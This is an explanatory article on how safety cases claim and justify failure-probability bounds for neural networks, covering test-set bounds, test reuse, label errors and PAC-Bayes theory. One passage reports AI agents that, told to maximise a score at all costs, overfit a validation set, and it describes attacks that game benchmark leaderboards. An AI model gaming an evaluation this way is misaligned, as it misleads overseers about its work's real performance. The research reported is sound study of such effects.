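# Probabilistic safety arguments for neural networks: how a bound on generalisation error is claimed, supported and weakened

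## What a failure probability means for a neural network, and what a safety case does with it

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs, rather than following rules written by an engineer. Engineers build such networks into cars, aircraft and underwater vehicles, where a wrong output can injure people. Before such a system enters service, its builders usually have to make a safety case to persuade someone, often a regulator, that it is safe enough. The safety case may claim an upper limit on how often the network gives a wrong output, as a fraction of the times the system depends on it. Machine learning researchers call this fraction of wrong outputs the generalisation error. Reliability engineers, who work on systems such as nuclear plant shutdown systems, call it the probability of failure on demand. Under one assumption the two are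 the same quantity, which lets safety engineers apply reliability statistics to a trained network.

The running example is an obstacle detector on a vehicle. A forward-facing camera takes ten images a second, and a neural network labels each image "obstacle" or "clear". Each image is one demand, meaning one occasion on which the network must give a correct output. The builders require the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the network fails on a randomly chosen demand, to be at most 1 in 10,000, or 0.0001. Deriving such a figure from a target for the whole vehicle is a separate task, not covered here. Training has ended and the network no longer changes.

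### Claims, arguments and evidence

A widely quoted definition in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence procedure, describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in a British vocabulary for automated vehicles, has a similar definition but uses "acceptably safe" instead of "safe". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces calls for an explicit argument about safety to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. UK regulation now requires safety cases for nuclear energy.

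The argument is shaped like a tree. The top is a claim, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe on these roads". Reasoning connects it to narrower claims below, and the branches end in evidence such as test reports, proofs and records of use. "Acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) replaces it one level down with the claim that the system satisfies all its safety requirements. The argument must then also support a side-claim that a vehicle which satisfies those requirements is safe enough. One of the requirements, several levels further down, is that the detector's pfd is at most 0.0001.

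*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example of how much work a single branch can take. An analyst has a test report and wants to claim a certain pfd with a certain confidence. At first the analyst uses the report to support the claim directly, but then splits the argument into two steps. The report establishes that the system passed N tests, and the analyst uses a statistical model to get from that result to the claim about the pfd. But "passed N tests" is too loose, because nearly any system will pass N tests sooner or later if the tester ignores the failures. The analyst therefore changes it to N successive demands without failure, and no other failures. The analyst may also doubt whether the testers ran the software that will go into service, and whether the test oracle, the means of judging whether an output is correct, was sound. For the obstacle detector, the oracle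 is whoever labelled the test images, and a labeller who overlooks the same half-hidden pedestrian as the network will record a success.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes a two-step way to build the part of a safety case that supports a pfd claim. First, an assessor uses evidence from collecting the data, choosing the network's architecture, training the network and checking the result to form some initial confidence in a bound, for instance 80% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0001. Then the network runs in the field, and the assessor counts demands and failures and raises or lowers that confidence accordingly. Zhao and colleagues calculate the confidence with conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a few justified beliefs and reports the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. They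 compare the scheme to how organisations already field risky systems, where the operator bears the risk and restricts use at first, then relaxes the restrictions as confidence grows.

The first step is less rigorous than the second. Zhao and colleagues showed how to derive a numerical bound from only one activity, a formal check of the network's robustness. They could not quantify how much error the other activities remove, and they expected assessors to rely on expert judgement and past experience. Their framework also applies only to networks that do not change in use.

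### The sum behind the number

Several safety standards do not require a failure probability for software. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid the idea and call for a rigorous development process instead. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) report in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that the software part of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, does not require engineers to quantify probabilities, and that ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, includes no explicit estimate of them for software. The reason is that a part that wears out fails at random moments, whereas a program fails because of a mistake that was in it from the start. A trained network is also deterministic in this sense, since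 it gives the same output, right or wrong, each time it is shown the same image. A failure probability for a network therefore needs an explanation of what is random.

It lies in which image comes next. Nobody can predict the exact sequence of scenes in front of the vehicle, but some scenes are common and others rare, and a probability distribution can describe that. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile. Generalisation error combines it with the network's mistakes. In the form that Zhao and colleagues give,

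$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{f_N(x) \neq f(x)\} \times Op(x)$$

Here x runs over every possible image, f_N(x) is the network's output for it, f(x) is the true answer, and Op(x) is the probability that the operational profile gives to that image. The term in braces equals 1 where the network differs from the truth and 0 where it agrees. In words: take every image the camera could deliver, keep the ones the network gets wrong, and add up their probabilities. (Generalisation error is easy to confuse with the generalisation gap, which is this error minus the error on the training data. A network can have a tiny gap and be wrong half the time.)

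Generalisation error depends on the operational profile as well as the network. Suppose the detector fails on every image of a cyclist in front of a low sun and on no others, and such images make up 1 in 20,000 of those on the vehicle's usual routes. Then G is 0.00005, half of what the requirement allows. If the vehicle moves to a town where such images make up 1 in 2,000, G rises to 0.0005, five times the limit, though the network is unchanged.

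G equals the pfd if every image is a demand and every wrong output counts as a failure. The pfd is then the chance that an image drawn at random from the operational profile is wrongly classified, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the wrongly classified images, or G. Pai proves this for networks that choose between two answers. The proof starts from the general definition in learning theory, where generalisation error is the expected value of a "loss", a penalty for each output. It needs the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the penalty grows with the size of the mistake, as in estimating the distance to an obstacle, the expected loss is an average in metres or squared metres, not a probability. Dong and colleagues start from reliability and reach the same quantity. They call it the probability of misclassification per random input, describe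 it as an extension of pfd, and write it with an integral instead of a sum because they treat images as continuous.

### Where error and failure come apart

The equality depends on counting each misclassification as a failure, and there are several ways for that to be wrong.

Some errors do no harm. In Dong and colleagues' traffic-light example, reading a red light as green is a safety matter, while reading a green light as red is only poor performance. If nine in ten of the obstacle detector's errors were harmless false alarms, a generalisation error of 0.0005 would mean a dangerous failure on only 0.00005 of demands, and a network whose total error was five times the limit would pass. Someone would have to justify classing the false alarms as harmless, since braking hard for nothing on a busy road could be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse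 Two-Channel Systems*, define a failure as a violation of the critical properties that the whole system's safety case assigns to the component. They prefer this to using the component's own detailed requirements, which in their experience are often wrong.

A second difficulty is that the formula assumes every image has one correct answer, given by the function f. Zhao and colleagues point out that people sometimes label the same image differently, which leaves an error that no classifier can remove, known as the Bayes error. Labellers might disagree, for example, about whether a plastic bag on the road is an obstacle. If two careful labellers disagree on 1 image in 1,000, a network that always agrees with the first will have an error rate of 0.001 when judged by the second's labels, ten times the requirement. At the level of 1 in 10,000, a measured error rate may therefore reflect the labelling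 about as much as the network's performance.

The rest of the system can also mask the network's errors. Pai works through the example of a warning system on an aircraft that is taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The network gets twelve images of the sign, and the software behind it confirms the sign if the network has detected it in at least six. The target is for the system to miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations. If misses on different images were independent, a network that missed the sign in one image out of ten would meet this target, because the chance of seven or more misses in twelve would be about 5 in 100,000 by the binomial formula.

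But successive video frames are nearly identical, and Pai says that the independence assumption does not hold. In the extreme case, where the network misses a sign in all twelve images or in none, the system fails once in ten operations, some 2,000 times as often as the binomial figure. Pai argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirement, and that engineers must check the finished component against real, correlated sequences. That seems right as far as it goes, but it also means that a network can meet the per-image requirement while the system fails to meet its own.

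*Safe AI* (2022) links the two levels with the conditional probability that the system is unsafe, given that its perception unit violates its specification. If that probability were 0.01 for the obstacle detector and the pfd were 0.0001, detector failures would make the system unsafe on one image in a million. Estimating the conditional probability is the hard part.

Harmless errors and masking both make the generalisation error an overestimate of the danger, so counting every misclassification as a failure is cautious in those two respects. But Kaindl and Kramer note that the computer running the network can also fail, and then the component does not perform its function, however well the network classifies. The probability of such a failure is additional to G.

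### A bound, and confidence in the bound

"The pfd is at most 0.0001" is a claim about the network on its roads, and it is true or false whatever anyone knows. Adding "we are 95% confident" makes it a claim about the evidence as well. The bound and the confidence can change separately, and an assessor can trade one for the other. Bloomfield and Rushby's example uses safety integrity levels, the standard grades of reliability. An assessor who is 90% confident that a system reaches level 3 might, with some additional modelling and assumptions, be 99% confident that it is better than level 2. Development standards require more checking of software whose failure would be worse. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) ask whether this extra checking justifies claiming a lower probability of failure or having more confidence in the same probability.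 A safety case should make clear which of the two is being claimed.

The remaining 5% covers the possibility that the bound is false. In that case the statement puts no limit on the true pfd, which could be 0.0002 or 0.2.

Littlewood and Rushby explain the difference with a coin. Even if a coin is known to be fair, nobody can predict the next toss, and studying the coin doesn't help. They call this aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. With an unfamiliar coin, there is also epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world, because we don't know whether the coin is fair. Tossing it and counting the heads reduces this uncertainty. The pfd corresponds to the coin's bias. It captures the aleatory uncertainty about which demand comes next and whether the network fails on it. Confidence in a bound on the pfd captures the assessor's epistemic uncertainty about the pfd itself.

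The 95% means different things in two schools of statistics. On the frequentist reading, the pfd is a fixed unknown number and the 95% describes the test procedure. Suppose the testers run 29,956 independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) demands from the operational profile and accept the network only if it never fails. A network with a pfd of exactly 0.0001 would pass with probability 0.9999 to the power 29,956, which is just under 5%, and a worse network would pass less often. The 95% therefore means that the procedure rejects a network this bad or worse at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that a network that has passed has a 95% chance of being good enough.

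The Bayesian reading gives that kind of answer, but the assessor must first state a prior, the beliefs about the pfd held before the test, which the results then turn into a posterior. Suppose two assessors agree that the detector's pfd is either 0.00005, which meets the requirement, or 0.0005, which does not. The first thinks the two values equally likely. The second has seen the training data and gives the lower value only a 10% chance. Both then see the detector handle 10,000 demands without a failure. The probability of such a record is about 61% if the pfd is 0.00005 and about 0.7% if it is 0.0005. By Bayes' rule, the first assessor ends up about 99% confident that the network meets its requirement, and the second about 91%. A frequentist will object that a safety claim should not depend on who makes it. A Bayesian can answer that the claim depended on the assessor anyway, and that stating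 the prior makes this explicit, so a regulator can challenge it.

Writers on safety cases tend to combine the readings, and do so coherently. Littlewood and Rushby treat the pfd as a frequency, the proportion of failures in an endless hypothetical series of independently selected demands, and the assessor's confidence as a degree of belief about that frequency. Zhao and colleagues do the same.

### Per demand and per hour

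A pfd of 0.0001 can still mean frequent errors. At ten images a second, the detector processes 36,000 demands an hour, so it would make an average of 3.6 errors an hour.

Reliability engineers keep two measures for this reason. Zhao and colleagues give the usual examples. The emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant waits for a rare event and then must work, so its natural measure is failure per demand. Flight control software works all the time, so its natural measure is failures per unit of time. IEC 61508 has a scale for each, with four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which level 4 is the most demanding. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, sets out the bands:

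| Safety integrity level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The obstacle detector belongs in the right-hand column. The middle column, where a pfd of 0.0001 would put it at the edge of the highest level, applies only to functions that face a demand no more than once a year, and a camera network exceeds that number in its first second. Zhao and colleagues attach the phrase "according to SIL-4" to a bound of 10⁻⁴ in one of their numerical examples, which is fair for a shutdown system. If each of the detector's errors were a dangerous failure, 3.6 an hour would be 360,000 times the upper limit of the lowest level. To get under that limit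 at 36,000 demands an hour, the pfd per image would have to be below about 3 in 10 billion.

Nobody would build the vehicle so that one wrong image causes a crash, and the masking that Pai describes closes some of this gap. Defining a demand more broadly closes more of it, at least on paper. If a demand is a whole encounter with an obstacle, from first sight to safe passage, and the vehicle has twenty encounters an hour, a pfd of 0.0001 per encounter means one failure in 500 hours of driving. This is a far stronger claim than the same pfd per image, but it is still 200 times too weak for level 1.

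## Held-out test sets and generalisation theorems

The most direct way to bound the obstacle detector's pfd is to run it on labelled images that were not used to build it and count the failures. Another way, from learning theory, is to compute a bound from the training images. Both methods assume that the images are i.i.d. draws from the operational profile, but they differ greatly in how much data they need to support a figure like 0.0001.

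### The exact bound for an untouched test set

Suppose the testers run n demands and the detector fails on k of them. If the pfd is p, the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

$$\Pr(\text{at most } k \text{ failures}) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

which is the ordinary binomial formula for tosses of a biased coin. This chance shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%, because with any larger pfd a result this good would turn up less than one time in twenty. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls for researchers to report classification results with this "test set bound". The calculation uses the exact distribution of the failure count, so no tighter bound is available from the count alone, as Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain note in *Bound to Disagree* (2026).

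With no failures, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, which is the source of the earlier figure of 29,956 failure-free demands for a pfd of 0.0001. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3.0/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 47,000 demands to support the same pfd. Two failures raise it to about 6.3/n, which would require about 63,000 demands.

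A network that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If the detector's true pfd is 0.00005, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 demands without a failure. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer to the builders. With 63,000 demands and up to two failures allowed, the detector with a pfd of 0.00005 passes 39% of the time.

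The testers have to choose the stopping rule before they start. Suppose they plan for 29,956 demands, see one failure, and decide to carry on to 47,400 and accept the network if it doesn't fail again. A network with a pfd of exactly 0.0001 now has two ways to pass, and its total probability of passing is about 7.6% instead of the 5% stated in the certificate. Each further extension increases this probability.

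At ten images a second, the camera produces 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but successive images do not count as independent demands. The mileage requirements for self-driving cars come from the same arithmetic, with miles in place of images.

Many papers on learning theory use a simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality. In the form that Walker and Lomuscio give in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024), for a network fixed in advance, the true error is with probability 1 − δ at most

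$$\text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 demands without a failure and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.012. The exact bound is 0.0003, forty times lower. Hoeffding's inequality is valid but loose, because it has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50%, where the failure count varies most. It doesn't use the fact that the count varies little when failures are rare. The bound also shrinks only with the square root of n, so reaching 0.0001 with it would take 150 million demands without a failure.

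A sharper formula replaces the square root with the binary relative entropy, kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which measures how far an observed error rate q is from a true rate p. The bound is the largest p for which kl(q‖p) is at most ln(1/δ)/n. When q is zero, the formula gives the rule of three again.

### Choosing among networks and reusing the test set

The derivation assumes that the network was fixed before anyone looked at the test images. Suppose a team trains 100 candidate networks, runs all of them on the same 29,956 images, and puts forward one that never failed. If every candidate has a pfd just above 0.0001, each has nearly a 5% chance of no failures. If they also fail independently, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 99%. The team could then almost always certify a network, at 95% confidence, as having a pfd of at most 0.0001, even though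 no candidate meets that bound.

When the list of candidates is fixed in advance, the team can correct the bound with relatively few extra test demands. It divides the allowed 5% chance of a false bound equally among the M candidates, a method called a union bound. The bound for a candidate that makes no errors in n demands then becomes ln(M/0.05)/n. Reaching 0.0001 takes about 76,000 demands with 100 candidates and about 99,000 with 1,000.

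Developers usually look at one result before deciding what to try next. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, explain that the network then depends on the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality and similar arguments no longer apply directly. Hiding the test images doesn't solve this, because the scores alone reveal information about them. In the worst case, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of queries. If the queries are fixed in advance, it only has to grow with the logarithm of that number.

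Reusing test sets has done less harm in practice than it could in the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten classes), whose original test sets researchers had been reusing for nearly ten years. They used the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

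Recht and colleagues divided the drop in accuracy on the new test sets into three parts: overfitting to the old test sets, a difference between the old and new distributions, and chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only about one point. Later models lost the least accuracy, although overfitting should have made them lose the most because they had been through more rounds of tuning. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. The most likely explanation was that the new images were slightly harder.

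*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the ImageNet accuracy drop to the replication itself. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images on selection frequency, the share of human raters who agree that an image shows its class. Each estimate came from only a few raters and was noisy, so some images were selected because their scores were too high by chance, and these were harder than their scores suggested. After Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies and corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

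This is useful for ranking models, but less so for a safety case. The best CIFAR-10 model scored 98.4% on the old test set, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.1% to 98.6% that allowed only for sampling error. On the new test set it scored 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, even though a careful team had chosen the new images to be as similar as possible to the old ones.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of this tuning. In each run they picked the best of 30 random hyperparameter settings, once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language task. Fregonara and colleagues call the effect small, and it is small for comparing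 models, because the rankings stayed almost the same.

The smallest of those inflations, 0.08 points, is an error rate of 0.0008, eight times the total error rate allowed for the detector. The inflation in points would be smaller for a network that rarely fails, because there are fewer failures for a test to miss, but it could be much larger as a fraction of the pfd. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner shows no failures where three were expected. Fregonara and colleagues also tested only random search, and warn that methods which learn from earlier scores could overfit more.

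AI agents now do some of this tuning. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents built on the language model Claude develop models for eight tasks. In one arrangement, an agent learned only whether each new model beat its best so far. This restriction barely hurt performance, and it makes a union bound practical, because an agent that submits 50 models and improves seven times can have seen only about 14 million different sequences of answers. On 5,000 images, the union bound widens the margin of error from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. If the seventh improved model made no errors, supporting a bound of 0.0001 would require about 214,000 demands, seven times as many as with an untouched test set.

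The agents behaved differently when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on data they had never used.

A vehicle team would probably want separate figures for night, rain, pedestrians and cyclists, but Allouah and Duchi show that this kind of feedback is riskier than a single score. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but the required size rises exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random "routers", each of which sends each question to one of two models, and combining them by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed results for each task, the attacker came first on the reused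 questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when it showed only a total. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. A safety case can avoid the question by using development sets for all detailed feedback and running the final test set once.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label can raise or lower the failure count. If the network is right and the label is wrong, the testers record a failure that did not happen, and the bound comes out too high. If the network and the label share a mistake, a real failure goes unrecorded. If the labels hide a fraction h of the detector's failures, the test measures p(1 − h) instead of p, and the bound on p when no failures are recorded becomes 3.0/(n(1 − h)). With half the failures hidden, the testers need 60,000 demands to support a bound of 10⁻⁴, and they cannot learn h from the test itself.

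Label errors are common even in the most studied datasets. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel the ImageNet validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The annotators also made mistakes. On a set of difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with them, the annotators accepted or added its answer about half the time.

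When a model fails on test images, the team will naturally recheck their labels and find mistakes, because images that good models misclassify are unusually likely to be mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels at 36% in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images. But rechecking only the failures can only lower the failure count, because any failures hidden by wrong labels are among the images recorded as successes. A fair check also relabels a random sample of the recorded successes. By the rule of three, that sample must contain about 30,000 images to rule out hidden failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

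### Bounds computed from the training data

Labels are expensive, and an image held back for testing cannot be used to train the network. Basing the bound on the training images would avoid the need to hold any back. Because training chooses the network for its low error on those images, such a bound must allow for the range of networks that training could have chosen.

The simplest way to allow for the choice of network is a union bound over every network that training could have produced. A network with d parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has up to 2³²ᵈ possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that is about 22d. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) describes networks trained to read handwritten digits from the 60,000 MNIST training images. For the largest, which has 4.2 million parameters, putting 22d into Hoeffding's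 inequality gives a bound of about 28, meaning an error rate of at most 2,800%. Even for the smallest, a linear classifier with 7,850 parameters, the bound is 120%. Learning theorists call such bounds vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

Bounds based on other measures of a network's size have been no tighter. Bazinet and colleagues computed one from the size of the weights and got about 300 million per cent on MNIST and a 22-digit percentage on CIFAR-10.

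In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to read house numbers, with an added penalty that pushed apart the internal representations of images from the same class. Training accuracy still reached nearly 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. Networks of the same size can therefore fit their training set almost perfectly and generalise either well or not at all. A bound that depends only on size and training error has to hold for the networks that merely memorise, so it is too loose to be useful for those that generalise.

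The PAC-Bayes theorem charges for something else, namely how far training moved the network from where it started. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat{R}(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}$$

The terms are as follows.

- n is the number of training items, which must be i.i.d.
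- P is a probability distribution over networks that the builders fix before seeing those items. The theory calls it a prior, but it differs from an assessor's prior about the pfd. Nobody has to believe in P. A poor choice makes the bound weak but not wrong.
- Q is the distribution over networks after training, usually the trained weights with random noise added. The builders may choose it in any way they like.
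- R̂(Q) is the average training error of networks drawn at random from Q, and R(Q) is their average true error, which is the unknown.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q. It is zero if training changed nothing and grows as Q concentrates on networks that P made unlikely. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.
- kl is the binary relative entropy from the test set bound. The bound on R(Q) is the largest value that satisfies the inequality.

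For 60,000 training items, a training error of 2%, a divergence of 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 9.2 and the right-hand side is 5,009/60,000, or 0.0835. kl(0.02‖p) reaches 0.0835 at p = 0.134, so the bound is a little over 13%. The version that Bazinet and colleagues state uses a square root, like Hoeffding's inequality, and would give 22%.

The divergence makes up nearly all of the complexity term, even though 5,000 nats is only about 900 bytes of information, far less than the file that holds the network. With zero training error, the bound would still be 8%. Lowering it to 0.0001 with the same divergence and no training errors would take about 50 million items. With 60,000 items, even a divergence of zero would not be enough, because the logarithm alone contributes 0.00015.

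Increasing the noise in Q makes it less concentrated and lowers the divergence, but the noisy networks make more mistakes. In a test by Göring and colleagues, a small amount of noise in the weights cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 67%. The theorem covers a network redrawn from Q for each prediction, but the vehicle carries one fixed network, so the builders need a further argument to apply the result to that network.

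### From 17% to 2%

Dziugaite and Roy published the first useful bounds of this kind for neural networks in 2017, after searching for the Q that minimised the bound. Later work improved the training and the choice of P, and in 2021 Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues brought the MNIST bound close to the measured error. Other researchers compressed the network, reasoning that a network with a short description cannot have memorised much. The table gives the main results, with those from before 2026 taken from Göring and colleagues.

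| Work | Data | What the bound covers | Measured test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy (2017) | MNIST | network with random weights | about 2.5% | about 17% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) | MNIST | network with random weights | about 1.4% | about 2.3% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | MNIST | fixed network | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | fixed network | 5.8% | 17.4% |
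| Göring and colleagues | MNIST | fixed network | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | fixed network | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | simple classifier on pretrained features | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | ImageNet | simple classifier on pretrained features | 20.9% | 23.1% |

Bounds have improved, and those of 2026 apply to ordinary fixed networks, but the best of them are tight because they use data kept out of training. Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of a simpler stand-in network, then add a bound on how often it disagrees with the original network. Computing the second bound requires images but no labels. They get their tightest results by training the stand-in on a random part of the training data and testing it on the rest, which gives a test set bound. Göring and colleagues likewise describe their proof as close to the hold-out tradition.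 They withhold some training examples, measure how often a simple classifier built on the network's internal features misclassifies them, and add two disagreement rates that link this classifier to the final network.

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* illustrates how much looser a bound from the training data can be than one from a held-out test set. It reports bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% on MNIST for deep networks whose measured error is 0.8% to 1.0%.

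An ordinary held-out test would have given a tighter bound in each case. The CIFAR-10 network with the 12.4% bound misclassified 4.3% of the 10,000 standard test images, which gives a 95% bound of under 4.7% by the exact binomial formula. Göring and colleagues had used the same images, without their labels, to measure one of the disagreement rates. Even with no errors or disagreements, their method would have given that network a bound of about 0.5%, or fifty times the detector's limit. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) also reports that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from a separate test set.

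### Language models

For language models, the achievement so far is a non-vacuous bound, meaning one that is better than the score for blind guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds, in bits, how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). For GPT-2 Small the bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for blind guessing. This guarantees that the model does at least as well as someone choosing blindly among 29,000 tokens instead of 50,000. Its measured score of 7.37 bits corresponds to choosing among about 165. For the larger Gemma-2B the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. None of these figures is a probability of failure, and there is no simple way to convert them into one.

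Compression has also been used to obtain bounds for larger models. Lotfi and colleagues obtained a non-vacuous bound for LLaMA 2 in 2024, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that it holds for a version with each weight compressed to two bits and may not hold for the original. Bazinet and colleagues avoid this problem with their disagreement method. For a GPT-2 model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, they obtain a bound of 0.152 on a penalty that can't exceed 0.18 and was measured at 0.010.

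The penalty is much smaller if the model stays fixed and developers choose only the prompt, meaning the instructions the model receives. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) takes this approach. Under a plain union bound, the penalty for a prompt of up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is at most about 357 nats. With 60,000 error-free examples, that gives an error bound of 0.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 3.6 million examples, which is far fewer than 50 million but still 120 times as many as an untouched test set requires.

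### Adding formal verification

Testing checks a network on one image at a time, but robustness verification can prove that the network gives the same output for every image within a set distance of a given one. Walker and Lomuscio ask how much such proofs could tighten a bound on generalisation error. They assume that the network is known to be correct throughout a region of the input space that contains a known share of the operational profile. They then average Hoeffding's inequality over the number of test points that could land in the region.

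The paper's worked example has 100 test points, a measured error of 5% and a verified region containing 21% of the probability. Verifying that region halves the chance that the original bound is wrong, from 5% to 2.5%. The table's column for the cut in the bound repeats the confidence figures, so it also lists 50%. Solving the paper's equation instead gives a cut of about 11% in the margin above the measured error, which the testers could also get by adding 26 test points. Halving the margin takes four times as many test points, an increase of 300%, but the table lists 4,300%. The equation gives almost no improvement when the test set contains no failures, which is the case that matters most for a target like 0.0001.

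This last result holds because, if the detector cannot fail inside the region, only the demands outside it give any information, and a random test set already contains those in the right proportion. Verification could still reduce the labelling needed, because images inside the verified region need no labels. With 30,000 random images, a region with 21% of the probability would save about 6,300 labels.

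A region that large is hard to find, because verified regions are usually tiny neighbourhoods of particular images, and a new camera image will rarely fall inside one. Walker and Lomuscio treat the region's probability as known, and suggest estimating it by counting how many fresh samples fall inside. If none do, the estimate supports no improvement. The region also has to be independent of the test set, so the verified neighbourhoods must be centred on images outside it.

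### What the theorems add to a test set

Generalisation theorems currently do not help to support a claimed pfd of 0.0001. The tightest bound in the table, 1.4%, is 140 times too high, whereas a test on 30,000 fresh images with no failures reaches the target without any learning theory. Kaindl and Kramer hoped in 2020 that such bounds would soon be used in the hazard analysis of whole systems, and some regulators ask for them. At present, an applicant would do better to give those regulators a bound calculated from test results with the binomial formula.

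The theorems are more useful during development. Langford suggested that bounds on training data can guide the design of learning algorithms, as Dziugaite and Roy did when they searched for a Q that minimises the bound. The three rates that Göring and colleagues measure help to identify why a network generalises badly. Disagreement bounds may have the most to offer safety engineers, because they can use unlabelled images, which a vehicle collects for free. They could show that a version of the detector compressed to fit the vehicle's computer behaves like the one the testers ran. Bazinet and colleagues tried this on two language models compressed to four bits per weight and bounded the disagreement at about 2%, which is still 200 times the detector's limit.

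Both methods assume that data are drawn from the operational profile, and this assumption is also easier to meet with a test set. The theorems require it of the training data, but good training practice is to collect extra examples of rare and dangerous scenes. Kaindl and Kramer's own procedure adds "edge cases" whenever the bound is too weak, and they admit that this may break the assumption. If night scenes make up half of the training images but only a twentieth of the driving, a PAC-Bayes bound computed from those images applies to a vehicle that does half its driving at night. Testers can draw their images separately, in the proportions that the vehicle will meet.

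## Robustness checks weighted by expected use

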